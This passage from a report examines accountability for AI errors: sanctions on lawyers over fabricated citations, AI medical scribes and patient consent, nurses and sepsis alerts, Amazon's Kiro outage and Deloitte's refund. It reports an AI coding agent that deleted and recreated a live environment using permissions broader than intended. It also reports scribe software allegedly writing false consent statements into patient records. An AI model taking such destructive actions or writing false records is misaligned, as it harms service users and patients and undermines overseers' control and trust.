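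Manasco publicly reprimanded Cranford, Reeves and Lunsford, disqualified them from the case and referred them to their licensing authorities. All three also had to send her order to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every case they had pending. She did not sanction an associate who had been copied in on the drafts but had not worked on them, or another lawyer whose name Cranford had included by mistake. Both names had appeared in a signature block, so that alone was not enough to make a lawyer liable.

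Manasco thought harsher penalties were necessary because modest fines had failed to deter other lawyers. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach* argues for more calibrated sanctions. That argument is most persuasive for Cranford, who had followed his group's usual practice. Butler Snow told the court it needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify any filing they sign, even if a senior colleague sends it to them. A firm that had not made this clear arguably deserved some of the blame. But if Cranford could rely on Reeves, and Reeves did not check, nobody would have been responsible for making sure the cases were real.

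### The law clerk who lost her job

Senior lawyers can also rely too heavily on junior ones. In January 2026, a federal judge in Pennsylvania dealt with a motion containing at least eight defective citations (*Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, Kearney, 2026). Some cases were real but did not support the argument, and some quotations were inaccurate.

Yen-Yi Anderson, a New York lawyer, gave the work on the motion to a new law clerk who graduated in 2025. The clerk used Lexis+ AI and LexisNexis Protégé, paid professional research tools whose output still needed checking. Anderson said she had asked the clerk to double-check every citation, but she did not check them herself. After the court questioned the motion, she dismissed the clerk and made breaches of her new AI policy punishable by immediate termination.

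Kearney ordered Anderson to pay $4,000 of her own money to a legal charity's project. He did not fine the local counsel, Jeffrey Goldin, who had signed without reading the cases but had since taken a course on AI and changed his procedures. He did order Goldin to send the decision and his AI policy to a lawyers' association as a lesson to others. Kearney wrote that dismissing the clerk instead of correcting the motion "reflects a misallocation of responsibility". He did not sanction the clerk, but he had no employment claim before him, and the clerk was still out of work.

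Anderson also blamed the deadline, which had left three business days, including Halloween and Election Day. Kearney was unpersuaded because the dispute had begun in July and the client had contacted her firm in mid-October. By that reasoning, a firm could hardly excuse unchecked citations by blaming a lack of time that it had caused.

Courts may be more lenient about a late handover when someone else caused it. In November 2026 a Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. It is unclear which fact helped him more. Other penalties in 2026 were much heavier. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that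 a lawyer in New York, whose false citations had already ended his case, had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who exposed them.

### Ayinde: what an English court expects from managers

The English High Court has said more about the people who run law firms. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) ruled on two cases of actual or suspected AI misuse. In one, Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, had cited five non-existent cases for a man seeking housing from his local council. She denied using AI for her research, but accepted that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. An earlier judge had ordered Forey and Haringey Law Centre, the charity that instructed her, to pay £2,000 each.

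Sunnelah Hussain, a paralegal at the law centre, had sent the council an email, drafted by Forey, that dismissed the errors as "cosmetic". Her supervisor had told her to send it. Sharp found that Hussain was not at fault in any way, because she had referred everything to the supervisor or the barrister and followed their instructions. Cranford was sanctioned in Alabama even though he had relied on his supervisor, but he was a qualified lawyer who had signed the motions. Hussain was neither a solicitor nor a barrister, and she had not signed the document containing the false citations.

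Lawyers who rely on AI research done by someone else must also check it, just as they must when they rely on a trainee's work. Solicitors remain accountable for work that others carry out for them. Sharp said that managing partners and the heads of barristers' chambers must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands and meets their duties when using AI. In future cases, the court will ask whether they have done so.

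The court did not start contempt proceedings against either lawyer, according to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025). Its warning to managers could still matter for AI mandates. A managing partner who set a usage quota, left no time for checking and then issued a policy telling everyone to check would struggle to show that the policy was practical or effective. Doughty Street Chambers' *Is your firm or chambers ready* warns that supervisors could face consequences, but the judgment did not specify how much time or training they must provide.

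### The supervisor's duties and the junior's limited protection

Lawyers can also face professional discipline, separate from a judge's sanctions. Each U.S. state has its own disciplinary rules, mostly based on the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules.

Rule 5.1 requires partners and other managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures to keep its lawyers within the rules. Direct supervisors must make similar efforts for each lawyer they supervise. They are responsible for a junior's violation if they order or knowingly approve it, or if they learn of it in time to limit the damage and do nothing. Rule 5.3 creates comparable duties to supervise paralegals and other non-lawyers, and the ABA also applies it to outside services, including AI tools.

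Under Rule 5.2, a junior lawyer must follow the professional rules even when acting on someone else's orders. The one exception is that a junior does not break the rules by following a supervisor's reasonable resolution of an arguable question of professional duty. An official comment adds that orders may also matter in deciding whether the junior had the knowledge that some violations require. For example, a junior who files a baseless document on instructions is not guilty of professional misconduct unless they knew it was baseless. Rule 11 is stricter, because judges applying it ask what the signer should have known.

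The exception would probably apply to some AI instructions and not others:

| Partner's instruction | Is the question arguable? | Would Rule 5.2 protect the junior? |
|---|---|---|
| File the brief without checking that its cases exist | No | No |
| Check a sample of the AI's summaries of 10,000 documents | Often | Probably, if the sample suits the task |
| Put client papers into a closed AI system without asking the client | Often | Probably, if the partner has investigated how it handles data |
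| Bill the client for hours that AI saved | No | No |

### Thirty citations and two hours to check them

Suppose a partner tells an associate to use the firm's AI tool to draft a motion. The draft cites 30 cases, and she has two hours before the filing deadline. Finding each case in a legal database takes a minute, and reading enough to confirm that it supports the argument takes another 12.

She can confirm in half an hour that all 30 cases exist, which would have caught the fabrications in *Wadsworth*. In the remaining 90 minutes she can read seven of them properly, leaving 23 unread. If the AI has misdescribed one real case in 20, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 23 is wrong is

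1 − 0.95²³ ≈ 69%.

A full check would take six and a half hours. If she signs after two hours, a judge would consider whether her inquiry was reasonable in the circumstances. The committee that drafted the modern Rule 11 listed the time available as one relevant factor. She would therefore have a better defence than Cranford, who checked nothing, but still a weak one if the firm could have started earlier or asked for an extension. Rule 5.2 would not help her much either, because it is hardly arguable that a lawyer may present cases to a court without knowing what they say.

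The partner would also risk sanctions because, as Kearney noted, lawyers cannot avoid them by directing a subordinate to file a document that breaks Rule 11. If the partner signed alone, a judge would probably focus on the partner, as happened with Anderson. The associate would then be less likely to be sanctioned by the court, but the firm could still blame her for the errors.

She could cut the motion to the nine citations she has time to verify, or ask the partner to seek more time. She should probably put the problem in writing, so the partner cannot later claim to have believed she had checked everything. If the partner insists on all 30, she can refuse to sign.

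### What ABA Opinion 512 requires

The ABA's ethics committee addressed these problems in Formal Opinion 512, issued on 29 July 2024, which Muchman (2024) describes in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*. The opinion is advisory, but state regulators often take such opinions into account. To be competent, a lawyer must reasonably understand what the particular tool can and cannot do. How much the lawyer must check its output depends on the tool and the task. Managers must set clear policies on which uses of AI the firm permits, and supervisors must make sure that staff are trained and follow those policies.

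The opinion's advice on fees affects how much a firm gains from a mandate. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time spent, including time spent checking the AI's work. If a motion that used to take ten hours now takes one to draft and six and a half to check, the client pays for seven and a half. Under a fixed fee, the firm keeps the savings, so it has more reason to rush the checking. But the committee warned that it may be unreasonable to charge the same fixed fee for work that AI has made much faster.

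A lawyer also needs a client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a "self-learning" AI tool, which may use what one person types to answer someone else. The committee was especially concerned about these tools. Law Week Colorado's *ABA Warns Attorneys About AI Disclosures in New Ethics Opinion* describes how such a tool could reveal one client's information to a lawyer working on another matter, who might then pass it on or file it with a court. The risk exists even within a single firm, according to 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA's Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice*.

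A standard clause in the engagement letter, the contract a client signs when hiring a lawyer, does not count as informed consent. Zuva's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* quotes the ABA committee as rejecting "general, boiler-plate provisions" that purport to authorise AI use. Such a clause might say only that the firm may use AI to improve its service, without telling the client which information the lawyer will enter, who might see it or how they could use it against the client. The lawyer has to explain these risks, the reasons for using the tool and its benefits to the case.

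The committee accepted that this would be difficult, because lawyers themselves may not be able to predict what a self-learning tool will reveal. A lawyer who cannot explain the risk cannot obtain informed consent to it. Lawyers still need that consent when their firm orders them to use AI, so an associate must keep a client's information out of a self-learning tool unless the client has agreed. The client can therefore veto this use of AI, which the associate cannot do. A closed system that keeps each client's information separate may not need consent.

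Newer guidance applies similar principles to particular tools. In December 2025 the New York City Bar Association advised lawyers to get clients' consent before using AI to record or transcribe conversations with them. In May 2025 England's Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help recover small debts. Named solicitors remain accountable for its work, and the system may not propose case law because it might invent cases. An employer could limit a mandate similarly, requiring AI for routine letters but leaving legal research to people.

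### Does the duty to verify give lawyers a right to refuse?

If a lawyer must personally verify what they sign, an employer should not be able to order them to sign something they have had no chance to verify. Judge Rankin came close to saying this in *Wadsworth* when she wrote that lawyers who do not make a reasonable inquiry "should not sign the document". Rule 5.2 also supports this, since a supervisor's order does not excuse a clear violation.

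ABA Formal Opinion 06-441, a 2006 opinion on public defenders, also treats an impossible workload as an ethical problem that a junior lawyer may not simply accept. Lawyers with too many cases to represent each client competently must ask their supervisor for relief. If the supervisor's answer is unreasonable, they must take the problem further up the organisation and, if necessary, ask the court to let them withdraw. The opinion has nothing to do with technology, but an associate with too many AI drafts to check is in a similar position.

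These authorities support refusing to sign unchecked work, which is much narrower than refusing to use AI. If the associate had seven hours instead of two, she could verify all 30 citations and would have no professional reason to reject the tool. Opinion 512 suggests that lawyers may eventually have to use AI to do some tasks competently. The duty to verify therefore could not support a general exemption like the one the University of Kentucky gave David Durman. Clinicians' duties to patients raise a similar problem when software drafts their notes.

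A duty to refuse does not necessarily protect the lawyer's job either. In *Wieder v. Skala* (1992), New York's highest court let an associate sue for breach of contract after his firm allegedly dismissed him for insisting that it report a colleague's misconduct. The court reasoned that both sides had implicitly agreed to follow the profession's rules. But in *Jacobson v. Knepper & Moga* (1998), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a claim by a lawyer who said his firm had dismissed him for objecting to unlawful court filings, because it thought the ethical rules already protected the public well enough. That may be true, but a lawyer can still lose their job for obeying those rules. In England, whistleblowing law might protect a solicitor who warned a partner that unchecked citations could mislead the court, though it protects the warning more clearly than the refusal.

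No court or regulator appears to have decided that the duty to verify entitles a lawyer to refuse an AI mandate. This may be partly because courts investigate after someone cites an invented case in a filing, and an associate who refuses to sign may prevent that filing. If her firm then dismissed her, the dispute would be an employment matter, which the two sides could settle without a public ruling.

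## Doctors and nurses: AI note-taking, patient consent and the clinician's signature

Clinicians must check the records they sign, much as lawyers must check what they file. An AI scribe records the patient as well as the clinician, so if an employer expects clinicians to use one, they have to ask patients to accept a tool that the clinicians themselves may not be free to refuse.

### One consultation, from recording to signature

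Suppose a woman sees her doctor about a sore ankle at a clinic that uses AI note-taking software. The doctor tells her about the software, starts recording on a phone and examines her. The supplier's computers turn the audio into a transcript, and a language model condenses it into a draft note. The draft includes an instruction to start taking aspirin, which the doctor never suggested. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) lists this mistake among those that doctors found in real drafts. The doctor has to spot the mistake before signing the note, which then becomes part of the patient's medical record.

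| Step | Who agrees and who can decline | How errors enter |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The patient can decline; the doctor can if the employer allows it | A rushed explanation leaves the patient unaware of the recording |
| Recording | The patient can ask the doctor to stop | The microphone misses anything nobody says aloud |
| Transcription | Usually nobody gets another choice | The software mishears a drug's name or confuses the speakers |
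| Draft note | Usually nobody gets another choice | The model leaves out a symptom or invents an examination |
| Edit | The doctor can reject the draft and write the note by hand | The doctor overlooks a mistake |
| Signature | The doctor accepts responsibility, or refuses to sign until the note is right | Any remaining mistake enters the record |

One researcher told The Hospitalist that omissions are harder to catch than inventions because the rest of the note still makes sense. Some mistakes start with an interpreter, and a doctor who does not speak the patient's language can hardly correct them. In the simulated consultations described in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one scribe carried 11 of an interpreter's 20 errors into the note and another carried 12.

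### How often the drafts are wrong

Taylor and colleagues studied 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, who volunteered to try an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The doctors rated 356 of the scribe's drafts from their own visits, usually within hours of the visit. They found omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%. In 5.3% of drafts, an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. At that rate, a doctor who writes 28 notes a week would receive one or two such drafts.

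Of the 960 notes for which the supplier provided figures, the doctors left 14.9% unedited. This does not show that they were careless, since they had no concerns about roughly two-thirds of the drafts they rated. But the study covered only drafts, so it cannot show how many errors remained when the doctors signed.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one confirmed error in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Many of the consultations used actors or scripts, and none involved a real patient's visit. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, yet the note had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. The scribes had no access to patient records, which a hospital's system would often supply. Excluding the invented names and dates that a record might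 have prevented lowered the rate to 24.8%.

AI models searched for the errors and then tried to refute each one. Clinicians who checked samples upheld 32 of 33 findings. But the models confirmed 9.3% of a sample of suspected errors when told to be strict and 79% when told to be lenient. A hospital comparing two suppliers' error rates therefore needs to know how each supplier counted. Fox works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI and could benefit from evidence that scribes need checking.

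The organisation that chooses a scribe may give accuracy little weight. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes for doctors and other health providers. Accuracy counted for 4% of a supplier's score, and a supplier could score zero on it and still win approval. In tests on two simulated recordings, 12 of the approved scribes recorded the wrong drug and nine invented information. The consultant Will Falk told *Canadian Healthcare Technology* (2026) that the tests involved older AI and that newer systems are better. He is probably right, but that does not excuse giving accuracy so little weight in the scoring.

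The auditor also recommended that AI scribes require users to confirm they have reviewed each note. A confirmation button would create evidence against a doctor who missed an error but would not give doctors more time to review notes.

Clinicians' notes contain mistakes too. One supplier's study, which Fox and colleagues cite, found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) also reports that the AI tools did worse than clinicians, especially on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

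### The hospitals' case for scribes

Hospitals adopt AI scribes mainly because paperwork takes up so much of clinicians' time. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared how working time changed for 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe and 6,772 who did not, at five US academic health systems. Clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, a reduction of about 10%, and saw about half a patient more each week. Their work outside scheduled hours did not fall significantly.

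The 16 minutes saved is 3.3% of eight hours, and the extra half a visit is 1.7% of the 28 or so that these clinicians had each week. If the extra appointments were of ordinary length, they used up about half the time saved. For a doctor with 16 half-hour appointments, 16 minutes is one minute per patient, so the saving would disappear if a proper check of each note took a minute longer than the doctor now spends on it.

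A randomised trial found that the time AI scribes save depends on the product. Lukac and colleagues, in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to neither. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, while those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot saved no significant time. Both groups used their scribe in about a third of visits or fewer.

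Scribes may help with burnout even when they save little time, since a doctor who isn't typing can look at the patient. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* studied 263 clinicians and found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. That is a large improvement, but the study only compared clinicians before and after a month in which the tool was new. The randomised trial also found signs of less exhaustion. Patients may notice less difference. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no change in patient satisfaction scores for the clinicians who tried a scribe. A review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence on time savings as low in certainty.

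These results are better evidence for offering clinicians an AI scribe than for requiring one. At four of the five systems that Rotenstein and colleagues studied, clinicians chose whether to adopt the scribe, and those who expected to benefit were probably more likely to adopt it. A clinician who thinks while writing notes, or whose patients dislike being recorded, may gain nothing.

Hospitals have a better argument for controlling which AI scribe clinicians use than for requiring them to use one. At an Ontario hospital in 2024, a former employee's unapproved transcription tool recorded a discussion of patients and sent the notes to current and former staff. A hospital can prevent this by providing a secure tool and banning others, while still letting clinicians type their notes.

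### The lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare

Jose Saucedo says he only learned that his doctor's appointment had been recorded when he read the notes. He had visited a San Diego clinic in July 2025, three months after its owner, Sharp HealthCare, introduced an AI scribe made by Abridge. He sued in late November. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) describes a proposed class action in which Saucedo would also represent other patients. By the suit's estimate, Sharp HealthCare may have recorded more than 100,000 patients.

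California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it. The lawsuit alleges that Sharp HealthCare neither told patients about the recordings nor let them opt out. It also claims that sending the audio to Abridge broke a state law requiring providers to get written authorisation before sharing identifiable medical information with outside companies. Sharp might reply that privacy law lets providers use contractors for administrative work, but that would not answer the claim about secret recording.

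The lawsuit's most troubling allegation is that Abridge's software automatically added statements to medical notes that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when no such conversation had taken place. A court would normally treat a signed medical note as good evidence of what happened, but a sentence that software adds to every note is no evidence of consent. If the conversation never took place, a doctor who signs the note without deleting that sentence has also made a false statement in the patient's record, perhaps without noticing.

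The audio could show whether anyone asked Saucedo for consent. But he alleges in his lawsuit that the clinic told him the file might stay on the supplier's servers for only about a month, so it may have been deleted before he sued. Other patients may struggle to get their recordings. In August 2026, AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reported that a judge in Washington state had compared such audio to a doctor's handwritten notes and held that patients have no right to it.

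The complaint cites a state law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation, according to ArcaMax. Damages for 100,000 patients recorded once each would total $500 million, though a court might certify a much smaller class or none. Sharp HealthCare has declined to comment, and public reports mention no ruling or settlement.

Patients have since brought similar claims elsewhere. TechTarget reports a proposed class action filed in April 2026 against two other Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. A Pennsylvania lawsuit relies on that state's wiretapping law (O'Brien, 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*). In Ohio, patients allege that Dayton Children's Hospital let Abridge use recordings to improve its products (Van Alstin, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). If that is true, a patient's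 consent to AI note-taking did not cover this use of the recordings.

### Asking for consent under pressure

Therapists at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, must get patients' consent before they use Abridge, an AI note-taking tool. But several told The Markup that they did not know how long Abridge keeps the recordings, where it stores them or who can listen to them (*Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits*, 2026). They said that when they asked managers, they were assured only that Kaiser complies with the law. Therapists cannot give patients information they don't have, so the patients' consent is poorly informed.

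Kaiser does not appear to force therapists to use the scribe, and one of them, Ilana Marcucci-Morris, declined it. She is also a union steward who represents colleagues under investigation for late notes, and she said managers often recommend Abridge to them as a way to save time and avoid further discipline. She called this coercive because the therapist must "either lose their job or use the software". Her evidence comes from colleagues already in trouble, who may face more pressure than most. Kaiser's medical group says it tested the tool carefully and that doctors and patients have received it well.

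This pressure can also affect the patient's choice. A therapist who is behind on notes has more to type that evening each time a patient refuses to be recorded. The therapist may mention the recording quickly or call it routine, without meaning to mislead anyone. Patients who depend on the therapist may not want to seem difficult. If the employer also counts how often each clinician uses the scribe, a patient's refusal lowers the clinician's score.

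A clinician who dislikes the scribe but cannot refuse it has the opposite conflict. They may describe it in a way that encourages patients to say no, because if the patient refuses, the clinician doesn't have to use it either. That would also be an unfair way to ask for consent.

An employer could reduce both problems by letting clinicians opt out. If it won't, it could at least have someone else explain the recording to patients before the appointment, leave visits where the patient refuses recording out of any usage figures, and allow extra time for handwritten notes. Clinicians also need accurate answers about how recordings are stored and who can access them.

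### What medical regulators expect

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the national association of the US state boards that license and discipline doctors, adopted a policy on AI in April 2024. FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) makes the physician ultimately responsible for using AI and for checking records it creates. Under the policy, physicians should get consent before using an AI tool in a patient's care and explain how they will use and share the patient's data. The policy also recommends that doctors be told how AI systems use patient data, which Kaiser's therapists said they could not find out.

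The FSMB's reasoning assumes that the doctor had a choice. Its policy holds doctors responsible for how they act on an AI tool's advice once they have decided to use it. The FSMB asks hospitals that select AI for clinical decisions to provide training and performance reports, but it does not discuss doctors whose employers require them to use a tool. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association told Law360 that liability should be shared and should depend on who is best placed to prevent the harm. On that view, a hospital that picks an unreliable AI scribe and leaves doctors too little time between appointments to check its notes would bear some of the liability.

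The FSMB may soon address employers more directly. In May 2026 it approved a report on outside influence over doctors' clinical judgement, including restrictive employment arrangements, according to Hooper Lundy's *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence*. That month it also set up a group to draft recommendations on AI. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) lists consent, documentation and tools built into health systems' workflows among the group's subjects.

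NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says that clinicians can rely on implied rather than explicit consent when they use a scribe in a patient's own care. They must tell the patient at the start of the session, and they cannot use the scribe if the patient objects. As with employers' logs under European data protection law, the data is processed on a legal basis other than consent. This is more honest than a consent form that nobody feels able to refuse. But a patient who says nothing, perhaps because they are ill or anxious, counts as having agreed.

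NHS England holds the person using the scribe accountable for the accuracy of the record. That person must check every note "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review". Clinicians may also decide that a scribe is inappropriate, for example in a very sensitive conversation. A doctor could cite this discretion against an employer that demanded a scribe in every consultation, but it would not justify refusing the tool altogether. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that the organisation may still be liable for claims. According to Pulse, the guidance calls liability for AI products "complex and largely uncharted".

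Australia's health practitioner regulator, Ahpra, is stricter about consent than NHS England. In guidance first published in 2024, it tells practitioners to get patients' informed consent before using an AI scribe and suggests noting the patient's answer in the record. It also warns that recording a private conversation without consent can be a crime in parts of Australia. Practitioners must check the scribe's notes, even if the medicines regulator has approved the product.

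The three bodies' guidance does not cover what a clinician should do if an employer makes a scribe compulsory. Each body's guidance would support a doctor who refused to sign an unchecked note or record an unwilling patient. A doctor who simply preferred to write notes by hand would have to rely on a contract or the employer's goodwill.

### When a nurse disagrees with the software

Nurses often encounter AI as an alert or a score that recommends what to do next. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* described an alert at UC Davis Medical Center warning that a cancer patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The nurse, Melissa Beebe, thought the alert was wrong because leukaemia can produce similar signs. Hospital rules let her override it only with a doctor's approval, and she could face discipline if she was wrong. She took the blood sample the protocol required,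 although drawing blood could give the patient an infection.

The same article reported a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United, in which 24% said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those, 17% could override the algorithm, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% (about 7% of everyone surveyed) could not override it. These figures may not represent nurses generally, because the union campaigns against what it sees as unsafe AI and nurses with bad experiences may have been more willing to respond.

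Hospitals have good reasons to limit overrides. Sepsis can kill within hours, and a protocol protects patients when a tired or inexperienced nurse misses the signs. But the nurse can observe things the software cannot detect. A reasonable rule would let her depart from the recommendation if she records why, and would require a doctor to review urgent cases quickly.

Nurses' unions have tried to win such rules through protests and bargaining. In April 2024, nurses rallied outside Kaiser's San Francisco hospital against what they called untested AI. When nearly 15,000 nurses went on strike at large New York City hospitals in January 2026, their demands included AI safeguards, and their union said the resulting contracts contained some. A clause forbidding hospitals from disciplining nurses who reasonably override the software would help more at the bedside than a promise to consult nurses about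 new software.

Some US laws offer partial protection. In Texas, an employer may not punish a nurse for refusing to violate her professional duties. Under the state's "safe harbor" procedure, she can also ask a committee of nurses to review a disputed assignment. California prohibits hospitals from retaliating against staff who report concerns about patient safety. In 2021, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have let hospital staff override health technology when their professional judgement required it.

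Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (July 2026) asked boards to require records of when clinicians override or reject AI output. These records would help show whether human oversight is real. But unless nurses are protected from discipline, managers could use the records to single out those who override the AI most often.

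## Who answered for the errors

People can lose money, a job, a professional licence or their good name over a mistake in AI-assisted work, and these losses may fall on different people. Judges have fined lawyers for signing filings that cited invented cases, medical regulators hold clinicians responsible for the notes they sign, and journalists in Ohio withheld their bylines so that a chatbot's mistakes would not damage their reputations. After errors at Amazon and the consulting firm Deloitte, each company publicly explained what had gone wrong and whose fault it was.

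### The Kiro outage at Amazon Web Services

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services, failed for 13 hours after engineers let the AI coding tool Kiro make changes to it. Four people familiar with the matter described the incident in the Financial Times' February 2026 article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Kiro can act on its own, and the fix it selected was to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

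Two safeguards that might have prevented the deletion were missing. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them. A second person would also normally have had to approve the changes, but nobody did.

Amazon called this "user error, not AI error" and said it was a coincidence that AI was involved, because any developer tool could have caused the same problem. It has a point, since permissions exist to limit the damage from any mistake. But Gizmodo objected that although a person could have made this error, an AI agent did. "User error" is also misleading for a failure that involved how the company assigned permissions and approved changes. Amazon's own remedy went well beyond correcting one engineer, since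 it required peer review before anyone could change live systems and added staff training.

The engineers were under some pressure to use AI. The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) reports that two senior vice-presidents made Kiro the recommended AI development tool in November 2025. The Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking adoption closely. The target therefore existed by February 2026, earlier than the May date in Human Resources Director's account of the leaderboard. It is unclear whether the target applied in December.

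No public evidence connects the target to the outage. A developer could meet the target with one harmless request a week, without letting an agent alter a live system unsupervised. Still, if a company counts how often engineers use AI but doesn't check how carefully they use it, it gives them little reason to take care.

Amazon blamed a user again in March 2026, after its retail website had four severe incidents in a week, one of which locked shoppers out of the checkout for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, until somebody deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal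 wiki. The company acknowledged its systems had let the mistake do more damage than it should have.

Dave Treadwell, the executive who later told staff not to use AI for its own sake, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. According to heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*, experienced staff would have to review AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements. The engineer should perhaps have questioned the advice, but Amazon was urging engineers to use such tools and had left the wrong information where the tool would find it.

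### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients, for example by pausing their payments. Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, cost about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also quoted a court judgment about unlawful welfare debts, giving paragraph numbers that were not in the judgment, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025).

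The department had agreed to one use of AI, to help analyse the system's code. Deloitte's staff also used AI at the end of the project to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte described these tasks in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance has released, and wrote that everyone on the team had been trained to check AI output against the sources, and that their review had corrected some errors but missed others.

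A library catalogue would have shown that two of the cited books did not exist, but finding other errors required reading the sources. According to a media enquiry in correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, Deloitte cited a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support a point about system design. The article instead argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

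The department complained that Deloitte had never told it AI caused the errors, and said the firm had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. It demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the fee, and Deloitte repaid it. In October the firm's Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised and took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)). This was franker than the firm's September letter, in which it had presented the problem as a review that missed some mistakes.

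Individuals also faced consequences. The partner responsible for the report was leaving the firm by December, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). The department's secretary told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff, but she did not know how many. An unnamed source had earlier told Tadros and Karp that an internal review traced the problems to human error. None of these accounts establishes whether Deloitte punished the people who used the AI, the people who should have checked it, or both. No public evidence shows that Deloitte had required the team to use AI for the citations.

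After the refund, it was still disputed whether the rest of the report was worth paying for. Deloitte stood by its findings and the department kept the recommendations, but Rudge argued that nobody could trust them because the core analysis had relied on AI. The department published another corrected version in February 2026 (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025)). Eight months later, Western Australia asked Deloitte for money back over a different AI-aided report, on universities, that contained fake references and wrong sums (Stanciuc (2026), *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*).

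### Four ways to bear an error

The table covers the cases where an actual or alleged AI error reached a customer, court, client or reader. "Unknown" means the answer is not clear from public accounts.

| Case | Compensation or other payment | Workplace discipline | Professional standing | Public blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico's AI products | Unknown | Unknown | No licence at stake | Politico |
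| Ohio newspapers' chatbot | Unknown | Unknown | No licence at stake | The owner, USA Today Co. |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* | Three lawyers fined $5,000 in total | Unknown | One lawyer removed from the case | The lawyers |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Unknown | Unknown | Three lawyers reprimanded and referred to licensing authorities | Mostly the lawyers |
| *Lifetime Well v. IBSpot* | Supervising lawyer paid $4,000 to a charity's project | Law clerk dismissed | Unknown | The supervising lawyer |
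| *Ayinde v Haringey* | Barrister and law centre paid £2,000 each | Unknown | Barrister referred to her regulator | The barrister, with a warning to managers |
| Sharp HealthCare's AI scribe | Patients are suing; no ruling reported | Unknown | Unknown | Sharp HealthCare |
| Kiro outage | None reported | Unknown | No licence at stake | An unnamed "user" |
| Deloitte Australia | Firm repaid A$97,587 | Some staff reportedly disciplined; partner left | Unknown | Deloitte |

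Employers rarely announce whom they have disciplined, so the second column is mostly blank. Employees may have faced more consequences than the table records, so it does not show that employers usually answer for the errors.

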